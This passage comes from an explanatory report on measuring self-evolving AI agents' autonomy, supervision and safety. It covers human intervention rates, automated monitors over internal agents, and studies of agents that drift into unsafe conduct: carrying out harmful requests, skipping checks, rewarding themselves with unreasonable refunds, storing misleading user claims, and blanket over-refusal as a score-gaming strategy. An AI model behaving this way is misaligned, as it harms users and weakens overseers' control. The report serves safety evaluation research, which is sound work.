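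Papers can easily leave out the time people spend on resets, because a reset doesn't tell the robot what to do. Jiang's condition for autonomy rules out human intervention in the goals, actions, feedback and updates, and putting a cup back is not clearly any of these. Resets still affect what the robot learns. It always practises from a tidy starting position, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes, and a test that starts from the same position will not show whether it can.

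Jiang notes that running and resetting physical attempts takes a lot of resources, which limits how much a robot can practice. A tester should report the number of resets, the minutes they took and how long the robot worked between them. If a machine does the resetting, the tester should also report the time people spent building and repairing that machine.

### What a low count can mean

A low intervention rate can mean that the agent is competent, that its supervisor isn't paying attention or that the tasks are easy. If $p$ is the share of tasks on which the agent needs correcting, and $d$ is the share of those that the supervisor catches, then the expected number of corrections is roughly

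$$I \approx N \times p \times d$$

The number of corrections an agent receives depends on its supervisor and its tasks as well as its ability. A good agent that makes 2 mistakes in 100 tasks gets 2 corrections if its supervisor catches both. A poor agent that makes 20 mistakes also gets 2 if its supervisor catches only one in ten. An agent given only simple tasks may also get 2, then need 20 when the tasks get harder.

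An audit can help show whether a supervisor rarely intervened because the agent made few mistakes or because the supervisor missed them. Suppose the supervisor corrects mistakes in 2 of 100 tasks, and an expert then checks 50 of the other 98 and finds mistakes in 9. That suggests about 18 of the 98 contain mistakes, so the supervisor caught about 2 out of 20. The tester can also plant known errors and count how many the supervisor notices. Because easy tasks also reduce interventions, the tester should give every agent the same tasks, or at least report intervention rates separately by difficulty.

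Most benchmarks for self-evolving agents exclude people from the run, so they can't measure autonomy or the need for human intervention. In GDPevo and EdgeBench, every agent has an intervention rate of zero. Agents have to guess when they would otherwise have asked a sensible question, and they aren't penalized for a tendency to ask needless ones. Simulated users can show whether an agent asks when it should, but the tester decides in advance how patient and attentive they are. Measuring how much supervision an agent needs requires real supervisors, who differ from one another and become tired or careless.

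### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's study of supervision used data from late 2025 and early 2026, covering Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models. The results concern working time and permissions, because the study did not test the agents as self-evolving systems.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

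Counting only approvals or only interruptions would give a misleading measure of supervision, because experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking every step to watching for problems. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

If interventions on a self-evolving agent fall over a month, the agent may have learned, its user may have learned to write better requests, or the user may trust it more. A tester could separate changes in the agent from changes in the user by giving the first and last checkpoints to new supervisors who don't know which is which.

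The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of mistakes. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions in a sample of 500,000. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. A self-evolving agent could learn from corrections, but if it treated every interruption as criticism, it would learn the wrong lesson from users who already had the help they needed.

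Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. The user's answer counts as an intervention because it changes what the agent does. But a benchmark that penalised all interventions equally would favour agents that guess instead of asking, so benchmarks should count interventions the agent requests separately from those it doesn't.

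Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If supervisors had merely become careless, success would probably not have risen. The evidence is still indirect. Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, and staff may have become better at using the tool.

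Harder tasks can involve less supervision. Among the other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

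In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. An agent can therefore work unaided for a long time while a person still sets its direction.

### Measuring permissions

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy, similar to those for self-driving cars. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who advises when the agent asks, an approver who signs off on important steps, or an observer who watches and can stop the agent.

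These levels are easy to understand, but the same agent can be at several of them at once. For example, it might write reports while its user only observes, but need an approver for every payment. The levels are also ordered, but with no fixed distance between them, so an average of 3.5 over many tasks has no clear meaning. It is more informative to list the level for each type of action and whether the agent can change that level itself.

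*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools and controls when it acts. The score covers what effects the agent could have and how much oversight the code provides. The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for creating agents. The method doesn't require running the agent, so it avoids the cost and danger of letting it act.

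A self-evolving agent's score may go out of date after the next update. If the agent can edit its harness, the tester has to inspect every checkpoint. Even that may not be enough, because the agent can change its behaviour without changing any code. For example, Agent A, the invented expense-claims agent, could stop checking bank accounts because of one sentence in its notes. Supervision can also differ when the code is identical, as it does between Claude Code users who approve every action and those who approve none.

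Anthropic had Claude score actions, rather than code, from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, where a high autonomy score means that the agent appears to be operating independently. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Autonomy and risk therefore need separate measurements. The scores are only useful for comparing actions, because Claude assigned them without fixed criteria for each level.

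### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes people about eight hours. METR then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

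$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that someone can safely leave the agent alone for 12 hours.

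GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR has few tasks that take people that long. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

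The working times in Anthropic's field study are much shorter. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. This threshold then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays.

These figures can't be compared directly with METR's, because an agent may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. METR also tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, while Claude Code users interrupt, answer questions and have work to protect. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The longest turns are better evidence for this than the comparison with METR. They lengthened steadily and didn't jump whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were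 changing too.

A tester could in principle estimate a time horizon for every checkpoint of a self-evolving agent. But with a range as wide as 5 to 66 hours, even a doubling would be hard to detect unless both checkpoints attempted the same tasks many times. A longer horizon would also mean only that the agent can do harder work, since people could have chosen the lessons that improved it.

### Company estimates of AI-led research

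AI companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

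The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run. The scale goes from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

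Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal documents. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and the line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which written records may not show. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. The percentage also depends on how the raters weight different tasks. If AI leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one ten-hour task, AI leads 91% of the tasks but half of the working hours.

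Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* The remaining 12% is a share of code changes, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26% figure for AI-led work, which covers research and development more broadly, including work that produces no code.

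The two companies also classify human involvement differently. If an engineer asks for a new feature, an AI agent builds it, and the engineer requests one correction before approving it, Anthropic would probably rate the work as led by Claude. Google DeepMind would probably include it in the 88%, because a person steered the change. None of Anthropic's measured work reached level 5, so counting all work with any human involvement could put Anthropic close to 100%. Comparing the companies would require applying the same definition to similar samples of work from both.

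Anthropic's oversight figures show that a low intervention rate is hard to interpret when many agents run at once. In August, about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, which implies that people saw roughly one in every one to two million. The agents may rarely have needed human attention, or the reviewers may have had time for only 50 cases. Auditing a random sample of transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations.

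These figures do not show that Claude is a self-evolving agent. Claude may write the code and run the experiments for its successor, but people at Anthropic still supervise the work. A larger share of AI-led work also does not necessarily make research faster, since people may spend the time they save checking the AI's work. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code.

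There is some outside evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and outside researchers can't examine it to decide between them.

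## Measuring whether an agent stays safe as it changes

People can supervise an agent less closely only if it stays safe between checks, but any update can make a self-evolving agent less safe. The results of a safety test run before deployment may no longer apply a month later, so testers have to repeat the test as the agent evolves.

### The same tests at every checkpoint

The basic method uses a fixed set of safety probes. Some are harmful requests that the agent should refuse, and others are ordinary tasks with an unsafe shortcut. The tester runs them on a checkpoint from before any learning and on each later checkpoint. With $n$ probes, the safety rate at checkpoint $t$ and the drift since the start are

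$$S_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{t,i}, \qquad \text{drift}_t = S_t - S_0$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is 1 if the agent behaved safely on probe $i$ and 0 if it did not. Negative drift means the agent has become less safe.

The agent's permissions and the evaluator have to stay the same in every round. If an agent gains permission to send payments halfway through its task stream, it may make more unsafe payments only because it could not make any before. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems let the evaluator evolve along with the agent, so a better score may only mean that the evaluator's criteria have changed.

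As in other checkpoint tests, the agent should not update during the probes, and it should never see its safety scores. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) follows both rules. It also runs each probe on a paired agent that never evolves, which helps separate the effect of learning from the effect of a badly chosen probe.

Small sets of probes can miss large changes in safety. Fifty tests were enough to detect the change in Agent A, the invented expense-claims agent, which went from 1 unsafe payment to 9. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Agent B made 2 unsafe payments in 50 tests at both checkpoints, but its true rate could have doubled undetected, because 2 in 50 is consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

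### Ordinary drift and deliberate attacks

An agent can become unsafe because someone attacks it, for example by planting false information where the agent will read and store it. It can also become unsafe through ordinary work, when it draws the wrong lesson from tasks that went well. Chen and colleagues recommend testing the two separately. The test for changes caused by ordinary work exposes the agent to normal successes, failures, refusals and corrections, without anyone trying to corrupt it.

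The separation matters because the two causes can produce the same behaviour. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that save reusable skills. The agents first learn from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then do harmless tasks in a new session, where only the saved skills carry over. In one experiment, agents behaved harmfully in 41.3% of these final tasks after nine malicious learning tasks and in 16.0% after none, so the whole 41.3% should not be attributed to the attacker.

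Screening what the agent reads is less effective at preventing drift, because each experience may look harmless. The rest of this section is mostly about drift.

### Safety by what changes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-evolution that leads to unintended and harmful results "misevolution". It tests changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow separately. The table gives the share of tests with an unsafe result. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

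| What changed | Agent and test | Before | After | After a simple repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SEAgent, unsafe completion on RiOSWorld | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory | SE-Agent, requests for malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools | Eight models, reuse of tools they made | – | 65.5% | – |
| Workflow | AFlow, requests for malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SEAgent retrains its model on computer tasks that it sets itself, and RiOSWorld tests whether such agents do dangerous things on a computer. After training, the agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

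Greater competence could explain part of this rise. SEAgent's success on ordinary software tasks tripled, and an agent that is better at using a computer will complete more of the harmful tasks it attempts. Shao and colleagues therefore also measured how often the agent intended something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded. That rate rose in most risk categories too, so competence does not explain the whole rise.

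Another self-training system, Absolute-Zero, gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, with measurements taken every 10 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised its safety rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, changes only its memory. It wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies available, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. A one-sentence instruction to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

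Memory can also cause sudden changes. In a customer service simulation, an agent's safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Testing only at the beginning and end would have detected the collapse but not its timing, which a developer needs to know to choose a checkpoint to restore. The simulation used only 10 test queries at a time, so its exact rates are uncertain.

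In the tests of tools, each agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking a compressed folder, that might lead it to write a tool. It then faced a similar task in which a carelessly written tool would be dangerous. Agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these cases on average, either because the tool was faulty or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. This result alone does not show drift, because an agent that wrote new code for every task might make the same mistakes.

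AFlow searches for better ways to arrange the steps of a coding job. The arrangement it found makes three independent attempts, then combines them or chooses between them. With this change, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The repeated attempts could account for most of the drop. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time and the final step picks any program over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of the time. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to choose more detailed answers, even when the detail made them more harmful.

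### Drift from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that harmless experience can make agents less safe. The researchers gave agents only benign web or household tasks, let them store what they learned without changing the models' weights, and then tested them on harmful requests. Seven models took three safety tests each, and in all 21 comparisons the agents carried out more harmful requests after learning. Some of the increases were small, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every comparison.

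Stored experience also makes the model's input longer, which can affect behaviour. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra general instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With filler of the same length |
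|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The filler had little effect, so the content of the experience caused most of the change. That content is mainly about how to complete tasks. A note on how to light a stove is useful in most kitchens, but it doesn't cover when to refuse. Giving the agent more of these notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

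Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose because experience had fixed the format of the agent's output. Earlier, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful request only because its commands were badly formed. Such an agent has become more dangerous, but it may be no more willing to do harm. A test should record attempted harm separately from completed harm, as the RiOSWorld results do.

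Zhao and colleagues let agents keep learning during the test period and probed them every 20 steps. Unsafe behaviour rose quickly and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

Das and colleagues looked for the same kind of drift in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. Each of their 48 sequences has five learning tasks followed by five safety tests. The learning tasks reward habits such as thoroughness, which can do harm later. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the user requested it.

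The agents that evolved behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the 720 final tests, while the paired agents that did not evolve never did. This gap greatly exaggerates the typical effect, because Das and colleagues repeatedly revised the tests to find cases where the evolved agent failed and its pair stayed safe. Across all the versions they tried, evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). The 8-point gap is a better guide, though it is also affected by the search for failures. The final tests are useful as examples of how drift happens, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

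### When the agent stores something wrong

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a memory that already contains misleading entries, so it measures how agents handle bad memories more than how they acquire them. For example, an entry might record that coffee cured a headache but leave out the caution about drinking too much. The benchmark has 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that use tools. Agents answer three related queries in a row, and each response goes into memory before the next query. In half the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises caution.

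The following table averages the results for nine models. It shows the share of responses that were unsafe.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

On the questions, agents became less safe over the three rounds only when the user rewarded risk. On the tool tasks they became less safe either way, probably because the later tasks are harder to do safely rather than because bad memories build on one another. Xie and colleagues also gave the tool tasks to two models without memory, and their unsafe responses rose just as much. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 78% unsafe responses to 89% without memory and from 77% to 89% with it.

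On the first-round questions, misleading memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe answers to 67%, compared with 27% without it. A rising curve can also come from the order of the tests, so a comparison with no memory is essential.

PASB, the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, starts one step earlier by letting the agent decide what to store. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user makes a doubtful claim during a chat, such as that throwing belongings away is always wrong. The agent then answers three neutral requests in a new chat, such as one for a decluttering guide for a client. Only the agent's own notes carry over from the first chat. The run counts as a failure if an answer relies on the claim.

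Chen and colleagues cite results for twelve models in which agents failed in 45.0% of runs when they had not stored the claim and 71.9% when they had. In Mao and colleagues' results for sixteen models, the failure rates were 35.6% and 68.1%. Newer models did much better overall. With the same agent framework, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 15.2%.

The agents chose which claims to store, so the 27-point gap does not show that storing a claim raises failure by 27 points. Suppose an agreeable model stores 80% of claims and fails 70% of the time, while a sceptical model stores 20% and fails 20% of the time, and storing a claim changes neither model's failure rate. If both do the same number of runs, the failure rate is still 60% for stored claims and 30% for the rest.

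The real results are less extreme. In all 32 pairings of model and framework, agents failed more often after storing a claim, and the gap within the same pairing was still 25.3 points. But the claims also differed in how the user presented them. One framework stored 74% of those presented as a signed note and only 23% of those presented as an opinion.

In more direct evidence from an experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction against saving the claim cut storage from 22.8% of runs to 14.2%, and failure from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each stored claim raised the chance of failure by about 30 percentage points, the 8.6-point drop in storage would have reduced failure by only about 3 points, but failure fell by 6. The instruction therefore probably did more than prevent storage. The notes that agents still wrote were also less likely to present a user's claim as an established fact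 or a rule.

The cleanest test would run the same agent on the same tasks, first with its stored notes and then without them. *PAST-Bench* (2026) does this for personal agents, keeping the model, instructions, tools and limits the same within each pair of runs.

### Three proposed measures

The tests so far assess what the agent does. Chen and colleagues propose three measures that also cover which lessons it keeps, but researchers have not established these measures across benchmarks.

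Safe Promotion Rate concerns updates that give stored information a more lasting, more general or more active role, as when a note about one invoice becomes a rule for all invoices. Such a promotion is safe if the agent has permission to make it and the information keeps its original limits, such as where it came from and whom it concerns. If $\delta_t^{\star}$ is the update chosen at step $t$,

$$\text{SPR}_{0:T} = \frac{\#\{t \le T : \text{SafePromote}(\delta_t^{\star})\}}{\#\{t \le T : \text{Promote}(\delta_t^{\star})\}}$$

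Negative-Evidence Coverage is the share of safety-relevant experience other than success that the agent keeps or consults when it chooses updates. This includes correct refusals, failures, corrections and near misses. If the agent has $m_t$ such experiences at step $t$ and uses $k_t$ of them,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{k_0 + k_1 + \dots + k_T}{m_0 + m_1 + \dots + m_T}$$

The invented log below is from Agent G, which handles a company's payments.

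| Step | What happened | What the agent did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid a regular supplier correctly | Saved the steps as a procedure for that supplier |
| 2 | Refused to pay an unverified account | Deleted the record |
| 3 | A manager corrected a tax code | Made the correction a rule, as the manager asked |
| 4 | Skipped a bank check on a small invoice without any trouble | Made a rule to skip the check on all small invoices |
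| 5 | Stopped because an approval was missing | Deleted the record |
| 6 | Almost emailed a salary file to an outsider | Kept the record in its log and consulted it before the next update |
| 7 | Filed a monthly report correctly | Saved the steps as a procedure for that report |

Agent G made promotions at steps 1, 3, 4 and 7. All except the one at step 4 were safe, so its Safe Promotion Rate is 3/4, or 75%. Steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 produced negative evidence, and the agent used it at steps 3 and 6, so its Negative-Evidence Coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The agent remembers how to pay people better than when to withhold payment, which is the imbalance Zhao and colleagues found in real agents.

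Boundary Drift measures how much the agent's decisions on a fixed set of probes have changed:

$$\text{BD}_t = d\left(\mathbf{b}(\mathcal{A}_0),\, \mathbf{b}(\mathcal{A}_t)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{b}(\mathcal{A}_t)$ is the list of decisions at checkpoint $t$, and $d$ is a measure of distance that the tester chooses in advance. Suppose the tester uses four harmful requests, each paired with a similar legitimate one, and takes $d$ to be the share of decisions that changed. With 0 for refusing and 1 for going ahead, Agent G's decisions are:

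| | Four harmful requests | Four legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the log | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| After the log | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two of the eight decisions changed, so Boundary Drift is 0.25. The agent now goes ahead with two of the four harmful requests instead of one, but it no longer refuses a legitimate request. Boundary Drift counts the worse decision and the better one the same way, so the tester has to check the probes' labels to tell whether the agent became safer.

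The other two measures also depend on judgements that the formulas don't specify. Someone has to decide which promotions are safe, so a strict company and a lenient one could score the same log differently. Negative-Evidence Coverage includes only experience that occurred. An agent that never faced a request worth refusing has no negative evidence to keep, so its score is undefined.

### Refusing everything and never learning

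An agent can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing every request, and a Boundary Drift of zero by never updating. An agent that never updates also has no promotions to judge. Chen and colleagues treat its Safe Promotion Rate as undefined, so that it can't score 100% without updating.

The remedy for blanket refusal is to report two rates together:

$$\text{correct refusals} = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused}}{\text{harmful requests}}, \qquad \text{false refusals} = \frac{\text{legitimate requests refused}}{\text{legitimate requests}}$$

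The first rate should be high and the second low. Measuring both at every checkpoint shows whether the agent is getting better at telling the requests apart or just becoming more or less likely to act on any request.

Completion under policy, which Gao and colleagues list among the safety measures for self-evolving agents, combines usefulness with obedience to rules. It is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any of them:

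$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbf{1}[v_i=0]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is the number of rules it broke. Four invented agents each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones.

| | Refuses everything | Never updates | Learns to skip checks | Learns within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 100% | 90% | 70% | 91% |
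| False refusals | 100% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 0% | 55% | 82% | 74% |
| Completion under policy | 0% | 53% | 58% | 72% |

The agent that refuses everything would score best on correct refusals alone, and the one that skips checks would score best on completed tasks alone. The last agent scores highest on completion under policy. The agent that never updates scores reasonably well at any single checkpoint, but its completion under policy would stay at 53% across checkpoints while a good learner's would rise.

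Completion under policy counts only violations of written rules, and it counts a missing signature as much as a leaked password. Gao and colleagues also list the risk ratio, which measures how often an agent breaks each kind of rule.

Real agents face this trade-off. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks among their ordinary ones. When the agents stored records of refusing the harmful tasks, their unsafe behaviour rose much less, but they completed fewer legitimate tasks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, stricter rules for accepting updates likewise led agents to reject useful updates.

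A safety repair can appear to preserve an agent's usefulness if the tester measures usefulness only during learning. Mao and colleagues' *Practice Makes Unsafe* introduces SafeEvolve, which checks saved skills and removes their unsafe parts. In two configurations, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, and usefulness during learning fell by only 0.4 points. But Chen and colleagues note that success on legitimate tasks in the new session fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, so the agent had lost much of the benefit of its skills. A second version, which tests whether a repaired skill still works, reduced harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness in the new session within 1.3 points of the unrepaired agent's.

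An agent can also stop safely without refusing, since a task may be impossible because a file is missing, or possible only with someone's approval. Chen and colleagues recommend labelling each task by whether the agent is able to do it and whether it is allowed to. The agent should stop if the task is impossible and proceed if it is feasible and permitted. If the task needs approval, the agent should ask for it, and the tester should score such requests separately.

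### How long the tests run

Gao and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that "no benchmark tracks safety trajectories over extended evolution". Several studies have since tested safety after repeated updates, though most cover short periods.

| Study | Where the unsafe behaviour comes from | Comparison | When the agent takes safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues | Mostly ordinary learning | Agent before learning | Every 10 steps for 200 steps; every 10 rounds for 100 rounds |
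| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao and colleagues | Harmless tasks; harmful ones added in a separate experiment | Agent before learning; filler of equal length | Every 20 steps, with some runs beyond 800 |
| MemEvoBench, Xie and colleagues | Misleading memories and biased feedback | Agent without memory | Three rounds |
| PASB, Mao and colleagues | A user's doubtful claim | Runs that stored nothing | One later chat |
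| SkillMisevo-Bench, Mao and colleagues | Malicious tasks among harmless ones | Agent that saves no skills | During 18 learning tasks and in a new session |
| SEABench, Das and colleagues | Ordinary requests, chosen by a search for failures | Paired agent that never evolves | Five tests after five learning tasks |

The statement is still largely true of benchmarks, though not of research in general, since Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues have both published safety curves. The longest curves come from experiments that repeat existing safety tests, while the new benchmarks for self-evolving agents mostly stop after a few updates. None of these studies follows an agent through months of real work, where rare incidents like the well-rated refund have more time to occur.

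Most of the studies also let only one part of the agent change. Das and colleagues kept changes to instructions, memory and tools separate, which makes causes easier to identify but can't show how the changes interact. For example, an agent might write a note and a tool that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

### Retesting after a repair

When an agent fails a probe, a developer can delete the offending note, restore an earlier checkpoint or add a safety instruction. Running the probe again shows whether the repair works now, but not whether it will last, because the agent will keep learning from the same kind of work that caused the problem.

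Suppose a developer deletes Agent A's note that small expense claims need no bank check, and the agent passes the safety tests again. Most small claims are still honest, so over the next hundred claims the agent sees the same evidence as before and may write the same note. Developers would detect this only by testing the agent after it has learned from more claims.

A repair may also leave the original problem in place. In PASB, users asked agents to correct their stored notes over two turns of conversation. Failures fell to about the level of runs that had stored nothing, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which 80% of the harmful behaviour persisted after researchers deleted the record that an unsafe skill came from, because the skill itself remained.

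A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that the cause has gone. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, all 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, but only 15 still led to harm in the new session. The other six would have passed a test of behaviour alone, even though a later task might still trigger one of their unsafe skills. Testers need to inspect what the agent has stored as well as its behaviour.

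Chen and colleagues propose a fuller procedure. The tester lets the agent evolve, gives it unrelated tasks to create a delay, and then gives it a task that could trigger the unsafe behaviour. If the agent fails, the tester repairs it and everything derived from the faulty update, then runs the probes again. The agent then resumes learning for a fixed number of updates before the tester probes it again. If the problem returns, the number of updates it took is a useful result to report.

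The later probes should include legitimate tasks, because a repair can make the agent too cautious. They should also include new versions of the failed probe, because a safety instruction may cover only the original wording. The tester can find out which stored item caused the failure by comparing two copies of the agent that differ only in that item. Das and colleagues did not do this, so they can attribute a failure to an agent's learning as a whole but not to a particular note or tool.

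## Measuring what self-evolution costs

Self-evolution uses computing power for practice, reflection, rejected updates and safety tests of checkpoints. An agent that stays the same needs none of this. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how much it improves results on later tasks or lowers their cost, and on how many later tasks there are.

### The cost of learning and the cost of use

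Learning costs include those of practice tasks, reflection, and writing and testing updates. Usage costs come from later tasks and include the agent reading its own notes. When an agent learns on the job, a single task can involve both, so the tester has to record what each model call was for.

Writing updates often takes fewer tokens than the rest of the learning process. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent that edits its own code used about 33 million tokens to make changes over 100 rounds and another 51 million to evaluate the results. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the skill-writing method SkillBoost used 87 million more tokens than an agent that never updated. Of these, 22 million went to writing and revising skills, and the rest went to trying out new versions and carrying out the tasks.

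Some papers assume that learning costs little and don't measure it. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* estimates that one run through WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $25, based on agents without memory, and says memory should add very little. The trading results suggest that this assumption is reasonable for short notes, which raised total token use by 5% to 8%, but wrong for skills, which raised it by 50% to 256%.

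Gao and colleagues found that benchmark papers sometimes report total resource use but rarely say how much of it went to learning, such as reflection, memory updates or exploratory tool calls. Some recent papers on learning methods do report this. *SkillFocus* (2026) counts the tokens used on every attempted update, including rejected ones, and reports the cost of the final test separately. *AT-AT* (2026), which improves the descriptions of an agent's tools, reports the costs of both the improvement process and later sessions. It leaves out tasks on which a session failed with an error, though a user would still pay for those.

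Costs also come in several units, and none of them covers everything.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
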